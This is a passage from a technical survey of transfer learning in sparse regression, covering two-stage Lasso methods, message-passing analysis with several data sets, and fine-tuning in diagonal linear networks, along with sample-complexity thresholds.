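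The final weights are c v̂ + w, where c controls how much of the source values the student keeps. The extra penalty Δᵢ is a constant Δ for inputs that the first stage left out and zero for the others, so it transfers information about which inputs the first stage selected. Two earlier methods are special cases of this one. Trans-Lasso sets c = 1 and Δ = 0, and Pretraining Lasso varies c and Δ together through a single parameter.

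In the main example, 10% of the inputs matter in both tasks, with the same weights, and another 9% matter in each task alone. The source has 0.8 examples per weight. When the target has only 0.2, the source values help most, and the extra penalty makes little difference once c is well chosen. When the target has 0.6, the list helps most and the best c is close to zero. Simulations with 16,000 weights agreed fairly well with these predictions.

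Okajima and Obuchi conclude that a learner can usually tune just one of the two settings. Over a wide range of sample sizes, using only the list or only the values, whichever is better, gives an error within 10% of that from tuning both settings. The list works better at low noise, and they suggest this is because the first-stage values also contain errors from inputs that matter only in the source task. The values work better at high noise, and above a certain noise level the best Δ is exactly zero.

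Tests on real data showed both patterns. The extra penalty had almost no effect when predicting ratings from the words of film reviews. For reconstructing handwritten digits from random measurements, the list was more useful when the measurements were accurate. With 200 measurements of a 784-pixel image of a "1", the test error was 0.072 with the list alone, 0.082 with tuned values alone and 0.133 with Trans-Lasso. With noisier measurements, the differences between the two simple choices were within the statistical uncertainty.

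### Message passing with several data sets

Okajima and Obuchi's formula for the second stage is unproven because that stage reuses the target data. Wang and colleagues' message-passing theory allows such reuse. It covers the case where c = 1 and Δ = 0, as well as a smooth version of the list, in which the penalty on a weight falls as its first-stage value grows. In one example, the penalty is 205 for a first-stage value of 0 and about 15 for a value of 1. Their proof assumes that certain limits exist and that the equations for the final errors have a solution.

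Their algorithm keeps separate corrections for each data set but combines them when it updates the weights. For pooled data with uncorrelated inputs, state evolution gives data set e an effective noise variance of

τₑ² = σₑ² + Dₑ/αₑ.

Here σₑ² is the output noise, αₑ is the number of examples per weight, and Dₑ is the mean squared difference between the estimated weights and those of that data set's teacher. If the teachers differ, no single estimate can make Dₑ zero for every data set, so the difference between teachers acts as extra noise.

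The theory predicts that the error first falls and then rises as the Lasso penalty grows, and simulations with 400 weights confirmed this. It also predicts that source data can be more useful when their inputs have a different covariance from the target's. In one example, half of the source inputs had variance χ and the other half 1/χ, and the error fell as χ increased. The average input variance also rises with χ, which may explain part of the gain. The simulations used teachers with no zero weights, so they do not show how several sources would move the sparse-recovery threshold.

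### Networks whose weights are products

Fine-tuning continues training from a network's source weights, without an explicit list or penalty. Diagonal linear networks are a simple model of how these starting weights can have a similar effect. Their output Σᵢ aᵢbᵢxᵢ is linear in the inputs, but each effective weight wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ is the product of two trained weights.

Gradient descent with very small steps changes wᵢ at a speed proportional to aᵢ² + bᵢ², while aᵢ² − bᵢ² stays constant. If this constant is 2μ, the speed is proportional to √(wᵢ² + μ²). With μ = 0.001, an effective weight of 1 therefore moves about a thousand times as fast as one at zero under the same gradient. When there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the data, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. Very small starting values lead to roughly the vector with the smallest sum of absolute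 weights, as in the Lasso, while large ones lead to the vector with the smallest sum of squares.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study such a network when it keeps its first layer from the source task. They reset every second-layer weight to a value γ and arrange the network so that its output starts at zero. The first layer then affects only how easily each effective weight can grow.

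Training on the target minimises a penalty that is approximately wᵢ²/(2√kᵢ) for small weights and grows almost linearly for large ones. If the network's initial weights before source training were tiny,

√kᵢ = 2(1 + r)|vᵢ| + γ²,

where vᵢ is the source weight. The number r lies between −1 and 1 and describes the relative size of the two layers before source training, with a larger first layer at positive r. A large source weight makes the penalty on the same input smaller, so training favours inputs that the tasks share.

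Favouring shared inputs conflicts with sparsity. When r is near −1 and γ is zero, the penalty is close to the sum of absolute weights, which favours using few inputs but treats shared and new inputs alike. Raising r favours shared inputs but makes the penalty more like a sum of squares, which spreads the weight over many of them. A large γ removes both preferences. Anguita and colleagues prove that no starting scale gives the full benefit of both.

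The best value of r depends on the tasks. In the replica calculations, the source task uses 10% of the inputs. If the target task uses the same 10%, lowering r raises the error. If it uses only a tenth of those inputs, lowering r helps, because finding the few relevant ones matters more. A lower r can also help when there are fewer source examples than weights, even if the tasks share all their inputs, because it lets the network correct what it learned imperfectly from the source.

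Anguita and colleagues also trained a deep image classifier on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned it on two others, with 50 random choices of classes. Making the early layers smaller before training improved the results after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests, although the order of the individual scales was not always consistent.

### When fine-tuning matches a Lasso with the source list

Resetting the output to zero removes any preference for the source's signs. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) start from the source weights themselves. As the difference between the two layers, μ, goes to zero, training on exact outputs minimises a penalty with three cases:

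- |wᵢ| if the source weight was zero
- nothing if the source weight was non-zero and wᵢ keeps its sign
- 2|wᵢ| if wᵢ has the opposite sign

To leading order, the sizes of the source weights do not matter. Suppose the target has s non-zero weights. Let m be the number of these that are missing from the source or have the wrong sign there, and let f be the number of irrelevant inputs with non-zero source weights. Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the target exactly from a number of examples of order

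s + f + m ln d.

The network has to search among all d inputs only for the m weights that it must learn or relearn. If the source contains no irrelevant inputs and every inherited sign is correct, fine-tuning needs about as many examples as a Lasso that is given the source's list of inputs and leaves the weights on that list unpenalised. With a million weights and s = 1,000, the ordinary Lasso needs about 6,900 examples, from s ln(d/s), and fine-tuning with m = 20 and f = 0 needs about 1,300, both up to a constant factor.

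The threshold formula for imperfect lists extends to this penalty and gives the constants. A weight with the wrong inherited sign contributes 1 + 4t² instead of 1 + t², and an irrelevant inherited weight contributes (1 + g(2t))/2. For κ = 0.1, this gives the following thresholds.

| Starting weights | Examples per weight needed |
|---|---|
| Correct inputs and signs | 0.10 |
| A tenth of the relevant inputs missing | 0.15 |
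| A tenth of the signs wrong | 0.23 |
| As many irrelevant inputs as relevant ones, signs correct | 0.15 |
| Correct inputs, all signs wrong | 0.55 |
| No source | 0.33 |

A wrong sign increases the data needed more than a missing input does, because the penalty opposes the correct value. If every sign is wrong, fine-tuning needs more data than training without a source, even though the source has identified exactly the right inputs. The signs don't affect a Lasso that uses only the list of inputs. Each irrelevant inherited input adds only about half an example to the data needed, since its weight can grow freely in just one direction.

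With noisy outputs, training must stop before the network starts to fit the noise. Declèves and colleagues follow the limiting path of training, on which the network first refits the inherited weights and then adds or removes inputs in sudden steps. They prove that the path finds all the relevant inputs before it adds any new irrelevant ones if the number of examples is of order

s + f + m² + mf + m ln d.

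This result requires Gaussian inputs, relevant weights of comparable size and limited noise. It covers a practical stopping rule, which needs an upper bound on m + f. Unlike the Lasso with the source list, the stopped network may keep irrelevant inputs carried over from the source task.

The m² term weakens the guarantee when m is large. In the case with a million weights, it adds only 400 examples when m = 20 but 40,000 when m = 200, far more than the ordinary Lasso needs. Declèves and colleagues conjecture that a sharper proof would remove both this term and the mf term.
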